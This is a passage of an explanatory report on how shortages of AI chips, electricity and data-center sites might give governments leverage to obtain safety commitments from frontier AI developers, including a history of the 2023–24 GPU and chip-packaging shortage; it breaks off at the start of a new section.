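# Scarcity of chips, electricity and sites as a source of government leverage over AI developers

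## What frontier AI is built from, and when a shortage gives a government leverage

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models run on specialized chips, which need electricity and a site with a building to house them. Demand for chips, electricity and sites has exceeded supply since about 2023. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, last updated in November 2026. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists.

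A government that can grant or refuse one of these inputs may therefore be able to offer a license, a permit or a grid connection in return for a safety commitment. Such a commitment is a promise about security, testing, reporting or restraint that the developer would not otherwise have made or kept. Whether the developer agrees will depend on how badly it needs the input and whether it could get it elsewhere.

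### One gigawatt, from wafer to running model

The industry measures AI capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electric power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so a 1 GW project is large but no longer unusual.

Frontier AI starts with a chip design. Nvidia's designs made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. According to Epoch AI's data on chip components, Google designs its own accelerators (chips built for AI computation) with help from Broadcom, and Amazon does so with help from Marvell and Alchip. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the chips for all three companies, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the designs onto silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines.

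In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated how many EUV machines are needed to make a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. A gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer silicon, 6,000 of 5-nanometer silicon and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so three and a half machines can do this work in a year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished gigawatt.

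SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. They ship it to TSMC, which joins the processor and memory into one accelerator in a step called advanced packaging (TSMC's version is CoWoS). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so a late delivery of memory leaves processors that are already fabricated waiting to be packaged.

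Companies such as Foxconn and Dell then assemble the accelerators into servers. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as an ordinary data-center rack, and needs liquid cooling. Epoch AI's ratios imply that if a site draws one gigawatt, about 410 megawatts (MW) go to the GPUs, 220 MW to the rest of the servers, 90 MW to networking and other computing equipment, and nearly 290 MW to cooling, lighting and losses. At roughly 1,000 watts per chip, 410 MW is enough for about 400,000 GPUs.

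All this needs a powered site, meaning land with permits and a usable supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, which covers 875 acres and will draw about as much power as Seattle. Building it takes a few thousand construction workers, around two years and $32 billion. To draw on the grid, a site must first go through interconnection, in which the utility or grid operator studies the new load, crews install lines and transformers, and the parties sign an agreement. Abilene's builders planned to start on gas turbines beside the data center (on-site generation) and connect to the grid later.

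In the last step, the developer usually leases computing capacity. Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 2 to 2.5 GW in early 2026. They rent much of it from the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta) and from smaller providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave. The company that holds the permit or buys the chips is therefore often the developer's landlord, and a safety condition that a government sets for that company applies to the developer only if the lease includes it.

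### Binding constraints, shadow prices and lead times

Running a gigawatt of computation takes all of these inputs at once, so the scarcest one limits the total. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 1 GW, buildings for 1.2 GW and grid connections for 0.7 GW, so it can run only 0.7 GW. Another 0.1 GW of connections would raise that to 0.8 GW, while another 0.1 GW of chips would sit unused. Grid connections are the binding constraint, meaning the only input for which a little more would let the developer run more computation now.

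The shadow price of an input is what one more unit of it would be worth to the developer. In the example, it is zero for chips and buildings and very high for connections. Patel puts the yearly rent of a gigawatt at about $10 billion, so the extra 0.1 GW would be worth up to $1 billion a year, with chips already bought and waiting. The electricity itself would cost about $60 million under the assumptions in Epoch AI's data center cost model (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and servers running at 71% of capacity). Energy is only about 7% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt in that model. An input's share of the bill is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer would give up to get it. Transformers, for example, make up about 5% of the cost of building a gigawatt, according to figures from the brokerage Bernstein reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, but a site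 can't run without them.

Developers can substitute one input for another, but only a little. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, so a developer short of power can buy newer chips and get more computation from the same connection. Experts disagree about which input is the main constraint. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the most acute constraint on American computing capacity, whereas an Epoch AI newsletter of December 2025 argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main constraint can differ between companies in the same month, and identifying it takes evidence on prices, queues and idle equipment.

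How long a shortage lasts depends on lead time, the time between ordering an input and being able to use it. A chip factory takes two to three years to build. Patel says a data center takes less than a year and that Amazon has built one in eight months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the very large sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Size probably explains much of the gap. If a developer can get what it lacks within eight months of ordering it, a government has about eight months to use the shortage as leverage.

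### When scarcity becomes leverage

Leverage here means what a government can obtain from a developer by granting or refusing access to chips, electricity or sites. The most it can obtain is the difference between what that access is worth to the developer and what the developer's best alternative is worth.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that sociologists were wrong to treat power as something a person or group has. Saying that X has power means nothing unless one specifies over whom, because power "resides implicitly in the other's dependency." Actor B depends more on actor A the more B wants something that A can provide or block, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the expense and other drawbacks of doing so. Emerson wrote this as P(ab) = D(ba), meaning that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He measured that power by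 the resistance A could overcome, so a promise that a developer would have made anyway is no evidence of leverage.

Applied to a government and a frontier developer, this gives three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The input is scarce for this developer.
2. The government can withhold it.
3. The developer has no alternative nearly as good.

A shortage gives a government leverage only if the government controls the scarce supply. Patel describes a case from late 2025 in what he calls his own narrative, pieced together from supply-chain data. In his account, Google realized that it needed far more of its own TPU accelerators and asked TSMC for them. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps add 5% to 10% for 2026. More chips would have been worth a great deal to Google, but TSMC decided who got them, so a regulator could not have offered them in return for meeting safety demands.

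A government gains little leverage from controlling something developers can easily get elsewhere. The US government can refuse to lease any land it owns, but this would hardly affect most developers, because empty land is easy to find. They are short of land with power and permits. In 2025, Anthropic asked the government for leases on Defense and Energy Department land close to other federal land that could supply power, and complained of years of delay over permits and grid connections.

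The leverage a state gains by withholding a scarce permit or grid connection depends on the developer's alternatives. By August 2026, New York had imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest data centers, and the governor of Texas had ordered regulators to freeze approvals of new grid connections for data centers until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). A developer that New York turns away can go to the Midwest or the South, where power is generally easier to get. A refusal in Texas should hurt developers more, since the state's natural gas and lighter regulation draw gigawatt projects there. Even then, a developer with its own turbines can start without a grid connection.

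Emerson's theory also treats power as a potential that becomes visible only when one side makes a demand the other would rather refuse. A government that grants permits and asks for nothing may therefore still have leverage. Emerson expected lopsided relations to be unstable, because using power prompts the weaker side to rebalance. Developers can do this by reducing their need for the resource (algorithms that use less computation), finding another source (on-site turbines or chips of their own design), making themselves more valuable to the government (the promise of jobs and military advantage), or joining with others to cut off the government's alternatives (joint lobbying). The last two work because governments also depend on developers.

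### Do electricity and sites share what makes chips governable?

Most writing on this kind of control concerns chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, for example. Computing power is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, its supply is concentrated, with TSMC, ASML and Nvidia each dominating a stage of the supply chain.

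The leverage a government gains from these shortages has limits. Finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it, and an owner could hide one underground or within another industrial facility. Smugglers also get chips to buyers whom governments try to exclude. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that better algorithms may cut the number of chips a dangerous model needs, and that more countries may learn to make their own chips.

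Scarcity is separate from the four properties. Chips would be just as easy to count in a glut, but threatening to withhold them would then give a government no leverage. The properties affect whether a government can withhold an input and whether a developer can get around the refusal, and electricity and sites look different from chips on both points.

The electricity that AI chips use is easy to detect but harder to identify as AI. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100 chips with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, some twenty times as much as an average American household, and that analysts could almost always spot such a load if it had its own meter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, points out that a steady 10 MW load could be a hospital campus, a paper mill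 or a cryptocurrency mine. This ambiguity mostly disappears at the scale of frontier AI, because so few other customers use that much power. Excluding data centers and crypto mines, Parshall finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that average 150 MW or more, all in well-documented industries such as steel and oil refining.

Meters also measure electricity more precisely than anyone can measure computation, with errors of half a percent or less for common billing meters. But chips keep getting more efficient, so a limit of 100 MW allows about twice as much computation after 2.7 years. A utility can exclude a customer by refusing or cutting off a connection, but the customer can get around this by generating power on site. The biggest difference from chips is that electricity supply is less concentrated. The United States has some 12,000 to 15,000 utility-scale power plants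 on three separate grids, and Phenomenal World (2026) describes the system as a patchwork of private companies. A developer typically has to deal with one particular utility once it has chosen a location, but before then it can make many utilities compete for its business.

Sites are the most visible of the three. Epoch AI finds and tracks them using satellite images, which show rows of cooling equipment, and the permits that builders must file with local authorities. It cautions that who owns the chips and who uses the data center may remain unclear. A local government can block a project by refusing the permit. A site's acreage is a poor guide to its computing capacity, so the useful measure is the power it can draw.

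Sites are also very widely dispersed within the United States. Distance from users barely matters, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand words. Developers have less choice between countries. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure would equal about 5% of average US power generation, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. A developer can move from New York to Ohio quite easily, but moving all its data centers out of the United States would be far harder. This gives the federal government more leverage than any single state, provided that it has the legal power to refuse permission.

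### What a government might ask for

Conditional access means granting a license, permit, connection or lease only to those who accept stated obligations. American export controls already work this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the example of the Validated End User program of 2007, under which approved foreign buyers receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment if they submit to monitoring and keep promises about use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models internally, suggests a domestic version in which developers who cooperate on safety and security gain access to secure energy, land-use rights and faster permits.

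The demands a government could make range from easy to ruinous for a developer. The easiest to meet is reporting. A developer could disclose how much computing power it uses for training, or share its safety test results, as Executive Order 14110 required of American companies training large models until it was revoked in 2025. A government could also ask to test models for national-security risks before release, one of the practices in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model) is more demanding. Barnett and Scher want protection strong enough to resist the most capable states, and they judge that AI projects fall far short of it. Sastry and colleagues discuss monitoring what runs on the chips, physically limiting how many chips can work together, and requiring several parties to consent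 to a risky training run. The most severe demand is a halt to frontier development, which Barnett and Scher favor and which would remove most of a developer's reason for wanting a gigawatt of power.

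## How to tell which input is holding a developer back

### The smallest input sets the total

It helps to measure a developer's chips, power and finished buildings in one unit: the gigawatts of data center that each could support. At the ratios given above, about 400,000 current GPUs make 1 GW of chips. If the chips support K gigawatts, the power P and the buildings B, then the capacity the developer can use, U, is the smallest of the three:

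U = min(K, P, B)

The formula shows why only the binding constraint has a shadow price above zero. If P is smaller than both K and B, then U equals P, so a little more power raises U by the same amount, while more K or B leaves U unchanged. Extra power stops helping once P reaches the smaller of K and B.

A hypothetical developer has chips for 1.2 GW, buildings for 1.0 GW and power for 0.8 GW. It can power only 0.8 GW of its chips, so the other 0.4 GW, about 160,000 GPUs, sit unused. At Patel's figure of about $10 billion in rent per gigawatt a year, a government that could speed up a 0.2 GW grid connection would be offering the developer something worth up to $2 billion a year. Any more power would add nothing until the developer finished another building.

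Now suppose that half the chips arrive six months late. The developer then has chips to use only 0.6 GW, so the same grid connection is worth nothing to it until the rest arrive. But it still needs most of the power it has. If the government cut off 0.5 GW, the developer would be left with 0.3 GW and could run only half of the chips it has. A developer can therefore need an input even when its shadow price is zero, which means only that a little more or less of it would make no difference.

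The same reasoning applies inside a data center. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast the world's chips can answer users, and assumes that each step takes as long as the slower of two tasks, doing the calculations or moving data from memory. In its basic estimate, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the open model Kimi K2.6 is limited by moving data up to about 870 simultaneous users, and by calculations above that. With inputs three times as long, the limit changes at about 130 users. What holds a developer back can therefore depend on how it uses its hardware as well as on what hardware it owns.

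### Five signs of a shortage

Outsiders seldom know a developer's K, P and B, so they have to infer the binding constraint from what they can observe.

**Prices above production cost.** When an input sells for far more than it costs to make, buyers may be bidding against each other for it. But a seller with few competitors can keep its margin high even when it has plenty to sell, so a rising margin is better evidence than a high one. A modest price doesn't rule out a shortage either, since a supplier may ration its output instead of raising the price, as TSMC did in Patel's account of Google's request for more TPUs. Average electricity prices are a poor guide to what a new gigawatt connection would be worth next year, because they cover all customers, many of whom pay regulated rates. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) points out that US electricity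 prices, adjusted for inflation, have barely moved in twenty years, and reasonably concludes that supply stayed flat over that period because Americans didn't want much more power.

**Rental rates for old accelerators.** Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive. If their rental rates rise, customers probably can't get enough computing capacity of any kind. But the rate covers the chip, its power and its building, so a shortage of any of the three can raise it. Prices for inputs sold separately can help show which one is short. If it is power, uninstalled chips should get cheaper while space in a powered building gets more expensive. Rental figures also differ depending on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions in October 2026 put Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at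 $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, nearly 30% higher. Comparing an advertised rate from one month with a transaction rate from another could therefore make it look as if prices had changed when they hadn't.

A lengthening lead time suggests that orders are growing faster than supply, but a long lead time may be normal. In parts of the United States, new high-voltage lines often take more than a decade, according to McKinsey's *Powering AI*. A two-year wait for a transformer also doesn't delay a developer that must wait three years for chips.

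Removing one delay can expose another. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes an Oracle project in New Mexico that was to run on gas turbines at the site. The turbines could not get permits in time, so Oracle switched to fuel cells. The fuel cells also needed gas, but the only planned pipeline had lost its route across state land. The analysts moved their forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029.

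**Idle stock of the other inputs** is the most direct sign, because in the model any input that is not binding sits partly unused. But it can be hard to tell why an input is idle. Chips in a warehouse with nowhere to plug them in are evidence of a shortage of power or buildings, while installed chips that spend half their time waiting for data are not. City AM's *Half of AI’s most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert* reports a claim from the networking industry, which would gain if data connections were the cause.

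Idle power capacity can also be misleading, because power can be plentiful on average and still short at the peak. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons, so the American grid has capacity to spare for most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the grid could supply about 76 GW more if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25%, with the cuts made when demand peaks.

What buyers pay to get around a shortage can show which input is holding them back. Small gas turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50% more than large standard ones, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation instead of 36 to 48. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, even imported a gas plant from overseas. Buyers can afford this because the chips in a frontier data center cost about ten times as much as its power.

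Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, and that its owner should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of power to open a year sooner. The loss comes to about $5 billion per gigawatt, half of Patel's figure for annual rent. A delay postpones costs as well as income, which probably explains part of the difference.

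A government's leverage depends on the cost of the workaround. If a developer can start on time by spending an extra $300 million on turbines, it won't give a government concessions worth $1 billion for a grid connection. But companies adopt some workarounds for reasons other than a shortage. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of power industry leaders, 65% expected to use some on-site power, and they cited reliability as well as speed. Nearly 60% expected to keep on-site generation permanently by 2030, even where the grid was available.

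### Grid queues full of projects that nobody will build

The length of the queue for grid connections is the most quoted evidence of a power shortage, and some of the least reliable. In Texas, large users' requests to ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 they had reached about 474 GW. The record for electricity use by all ERCOT customers at once is 85.5 GW.

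Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the 445.8 GW in ERCOT's report for April 2026:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met the planning requirements | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power but not yet operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 | 1% |

Joining the queue was almost free. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* reported that a company only had to fill out an information form. According to McKinsey, so many joined because developers file the same project in several places to see which secures power first, and small firms seek connection rights to sell to companies with the money to build. McKinsey finds that requests from large users across the United States add up to nine times the demand it expects from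 data centers by 2030. Contracted and high-confidence projects alone come to twice that demand.

These requests make the queue overstate how much power developers want, and they can still slow down real projects. ERCOT (2026) reports that it used to study applications one at a time. Each large newcomer could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, which led to expensive restudies and delays. ERCOT now studies applications in batches. Applicants in the first batch will have to post financial security and prove control of their site by a deadline currently planned for June 2027.

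Ohio provides something close to an experiment. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) recounts that the utility AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centers after 50 customers asked for 30 GW. In July 2025, state regulators approved new terms that required a large data center to sign a 12-year contract, pay three years of charges if it left early and, unless its credit was very good, post collateral equal to half its minimum charges. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that developers then paid for studies of 13.0 GW and signed contracts for 5.6 GW, less than a fifth of the original requests.

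Some of the other 24 GW may have been real projects that technology companies took to another utility, since they had lobbied for shorter contracts. The 5.6 GW is what developers wanted on the new terms. Power may still have been scarce despite the fall. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for 12.2 GW before the new terms, more than the 8 to 10.5 GW that all its Ohio customers together use at the yearly peak, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

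Announcements of new data centers are inflated in much the same way. In spring 2026, several news outlets claimed that half of the American capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. They relied on the research firm Sightline Climate, which estimated that only about 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW. They argue that the delays are mostly in projects that could never have opened in 2026, such as a 5 GW "Data City" whose site showed no physical progress in satellite images. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data on data centers. Readers can't check most of their totals, but the individual cases are easier to verify and support the argument.

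A government that treats every request in the queue for electricity as real demand will overestimate its leverage. A speculator with no chips loses little by withdrawing, or by accepting safety conditions, since it will never train a model. The requests that matter come from applicants with a site, equipment on order and either their own chips or a tenant who has them.

### Executives who gain from naming a bottleneck

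People in the industry know things that outsiders don't, but many of them benefit when others believe in a particular bottleneck. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that China would win the AI race and gave its power supply as a reason. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and export controls on chips seem less important if the race depends on electricity. In TeleGeography's *Infrastructure, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a manager at Colt, a network company, says that people focus on the wrong constraint. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers and hyperscalers would like cheaper power, which gives them a reason to complain about it too.

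Utilities have an interest in high demand forecasts because, in many states, building new infrastructure is one of the few ways they can raise their rates, according to The New Republic's *What If Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers?*. Their critics have interests too. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay for electricity, accused AEP Ohio of counting "paper demand". According to Energy Central, the association claimed that even the 13 GW forecast was at least 3.3 GW too high.

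Someone with a stake in the answer can still be right. In early 2024, Musk predicted a shortage of transformers and then, within a year, of electricity. He also said that AI computing capacity was growing tenfold every six months. SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* used its own data on chip supply to reject the growth figure, but agreed that he was mostly right about the physical limits.

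Statements deserve more weight when they concern something the speaker can count. *AI's bottleneck is power* (ruima, 2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company was no longer short of GPUs but was short of power. He was in a position to know, and his claim could be checked against Microsoft's purchases. Huang's forecast about two countries is much harder to check. A statement is also more credible if it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a chip seller admits that customers have nowhere to install its chips.

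Even a truthful executive may use "power" loosely. Nadella, for example, was talking about both electricity and data centers built close to it. A developer with unfinished buildings and one waiting for a substation could both say they are short of power, but a faster grid connection would help only the second.

### How the limit changes with scale and time

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated what would delay a developer's next expansion at different levels of investment. The sums below are what the developer invests in computing capacity, not what a factory costs. Lead time is the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it.

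| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

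Small developers rarely face a physical limit, because cloud companies can provide hundreds of GPUs within days. Buying tens of thousands means negotiating and waiting for delivery; Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs usually need a new building, and a million or more may need a new power plant. An investment of $300 billion could require tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs. TSMC made only 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so existing factories might not be enough. Permits and preparation can add years to building a new factory.

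Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. If OpenAI's computing capacity kept growing at 2.2 times a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. The longer lead times would push that back to about 2035.

The estimates are rough, so the pattern is more useful than the exact numbers. xAI built its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and Epoch AI says a tenfold increase might add only four months. Patel's figure of less than a year for a data center also suggests that the middle rows overstate how long the most experienced builders need. At Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, the 2 to 2.5 GW that OpenAI and Anthropic each had in early 2026 would cost over $100 billion to build new. That puts them between the last two rows, where chip factories start to matter. A startup spending $20 million could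 still rent what it needs.

The answer also depends on how soon a developer wants more capacity. Over the next month, it can use only what has already arrived. Within two years it can put up a building or install turbines, and within five its suppliers can build a chip factory, if someone will finance it. So K, P and B should each include whatever will have arrived by a given date.

For the hypothetical developer, chips are the limit now. When the late delivery arrives in six months, the developer will have chips for 1.2 GW, and power will become the limit again at 0.8 GW. If it orders 0.6 GW of small turbines today and they start up in two years, it will then have power for 1.4 GW, and its buildings will be the limit at 1.0 GW. A government that controls only the grid connection can therefore ease the developer's limit between month six and month 24, so an offer made today would have to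 promise power that arrives during that period.

Sources disagree about power partly because they consider different time horizons. Epoch AI expects power shortages to add months, not years, to the time it takes to build data centers, because developers can pay for gas, solar and batteries or agree to use less at peak times. Electricity could still be the tightest constraint at present, as CSIS assumes. McKinsey is less optimistic than Epoch AI and expects the United States to need 30 to 55 GW of generating capacity by 2030 beyond what is already committed.

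### Why several inputs can look short at once

In April 2024, when GPUs were hard to get, Fortune's *The AI frenzy could fall flat as companies hoard chips* argued that the real shortage was of data centers. New ones took three to five years to build, and customers had already reserved most of the North American capacity due that year. Both shortages could exist at once, even though normally only one input limits each developer.

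Developers are short of different inputs. A company with a large chip order and no substation is short of power, while a rival that secured its sites early is short of chips. News reports that combine their complaints will make the whole industry look short of both.

Companies also order for different dates. A developer that lacks power today may be competing for chips to install in 2028, when it expects to have more power. Chips have no shadow price for it now, but chips for 2028 do, and its orders lengthen the queue for everyone. Rapid growth in demand adds to the queue. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens (pieces of text) AI models process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them at a given model size grows 3.4-fold. If developers expect demand to keep outgrowing capacity, they will try to reserve every input in advance.

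A developer that plans well may have no single input holding it back. Nobody wants to pay for chips that sit in a warehouse, so a competent developer arranges for chips, power and buildings to arrive together. Suppose it has exactly 1.0 GW of each. Another 0.1 GW of any one input is worth nothing without the other two, but losing 0.1 GW of any of them costs $1 billion a year. Its executives can truthfully say that they can't spare any of the three. A government could hurt such a developer badly by withdrawing one input, but would have little to offer by granting more of that input alone.

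## 2023–24: the shortage of GPUs and chip packaging

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's H100 GPU reached the market the following March. Nvidia promised that the H100 would offer three times the computing power of its predecessor, the A100, for twice the price. Demand for the H100 far exceeded supply. Cheah recalls in *$2 H100s* that startup founders and their investors hoped to overtake OpenAI by getting H100s before anyone else.

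### Waits of eleven months, then unwanted reservations

The research firm Omdia estimated that customers were waiting 36 to 52 weeks for H100 servers in autumn 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Nvidia sold nearly 500,000 H100s and A100s that quarter, and Omdia believed that Meta and Microsoft had each bought up to 150,000 H100s.

The waits then shortened quickly. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate by the bank UBS that they had fallen from eleven months to three or four. In April 2024, Dell's general manager in Taiwan put them at 8 to 12 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*. The table lists these waits alongside the rents that Cheah reports.

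| Period | Wait for H100s | Rent per H100 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, spring 2023 | no figure | about $4.70 |
| Peak, 2023 | 36–52 weeks | over $8 |
| Early 2024 | 3–4 months | about $2.85 |
| April 2024 | 8–12 weeks | no figure |
| August 2024 | no figure | $1–2 for a few days or weeks |

Rents at the peak were far above cost. Cheah estimates that an H100 cost about $50,000 to buy and install, excluding electricity and cooling. At $4.70 an hour, a chip in constant use would earn that back in about 15 months, and at $8 in under nine. Cheah runs a company that needs cheap GPUs, so he has an interest in saying the market has collapsed, but IntuitionLabs cites a SemiAnalysis index that also shows high rents, with the H100 at $6.62 an hour in late 2023.

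The later fall in rents is limited evidence about frontier developers, because it came partly from smaller companies renting out computing time they no longer needed. In 2023, many of these companies had signed contracts for three to five years, often paying at least half in advance, to get to the front of the line. Some then stopped training their own models because they could adapt free ones, such as Meta's Llama 3, at much lower cost. The computing time they rented out pushed down the price of small clusters. Cheah expected large clusters with fast networking to keep renting for $2.90 an hour or more, since the few teams that needed them had no other option.

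Frontier developers were still short of chips when waits eased for other buyers. The Taiwanese news site Anue cited OpenAI as an example of this in its report on Dell's shorter delivery times. In September 2024, when short-term GPU rentals cost $1 to $2 an hour, Nvidia's Jensen Huang still described relations with his customers as "really tense", according to Fortune (2024). A government that judged its leverage over OpenAI by the price of a small cluster would have underestimated that leverage.

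Electricity was a lesser problem in 2023, though not everywhere. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) calculated that a server with eight H100s needed 10.2 kW. Even if all the GPUs Nvidia sold that autumn quarter had been H100s, they would have drawn only about 640 MW before cooling, while the world's data centers used about 45 GW. But the paper also found that a lack of spare grid capacity was already slowing growth in several regions, and that large cloud companies were struggling to find suitable sites.

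### Why packaging was the narrow step

In 2023, packaging limited how many accelerators Nvidia could sell. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process mounts the processor and memory on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries many short connections between them. Nvidia couldn't substitute ordinary packaging because it cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip.

On July 20, 2023, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company had no trouble making the processors, but that capacity for CoWoS, its chip-packaging technology, was so tight that it could hardly meet all its customers' orders (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). He planned to double that capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year.

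TSMC had room to make more processors because the rest of its business was weak. It expected its revenue to fall by about 10% in 2023 as makers of phones, computers and other products cut their orders. AI processors brought in only about 6% of revenue, and in April 2024 TSMC (2024) still expected them to bring in only a low-teens percentage that year.

Packaging lines had no spare capacity. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold increase in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). TSMC also had reasons to be careful about expanding. On a July call, Liu had warned investors that nobody could project the "short-term frenzy" over AI far into the future, and the company was keeping its total investment for the year near the bottom of its planned range of $32 billion to $36 billion.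 An analyst on the same call recalled that packaging had earned TSMC less than its average margin, which may help explain why the company had so little packaging capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), whose data start in 2024, shows that the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. But across 2024 and 2025, they used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, the kind from which processors are made.

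To double their output, the four would have needed another 11% of the wafers, about an eighth of what everyone else was using. They could have outbid phone and PC makers for those wafers, but they had almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging, so they had to wait for TSMC to build more capacity.

In July 2024, Wei said that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging had more than doubled in a year and might double again, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). H100s were by then arriving within a few months, yet he expected supply to stay tight through 2025. The extra packaging helped Nvidia clear its backlog of H100 orders, but customers were already ordering newer chips that needed packaging too. By autumn 2024, Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, was sold out for a year ahead.

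Added packaging capacity also took months to result in chips that developers could use. TSMC's finished chips went to Foxconn, which built them into modules. Wistron then mounted eight modules on a board, server makers put the boards into machines, and cloud companies installed the machines. In a deliberately exaggerated example from SemiAnalysis, chips that entered production in early 2023 were not ready to rent until November.

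Epoch AI finds that the packaging shortage eased during 2025, although the four designers still took 80% to 85% of the supply. Wei was more cautious in July 2025, telling investors only that he was trying to "narrow the gap" (TSMC 2025). By then, capacity on TSMC's advanced wafer lines was also very tight.

### Suppliers decided who waited

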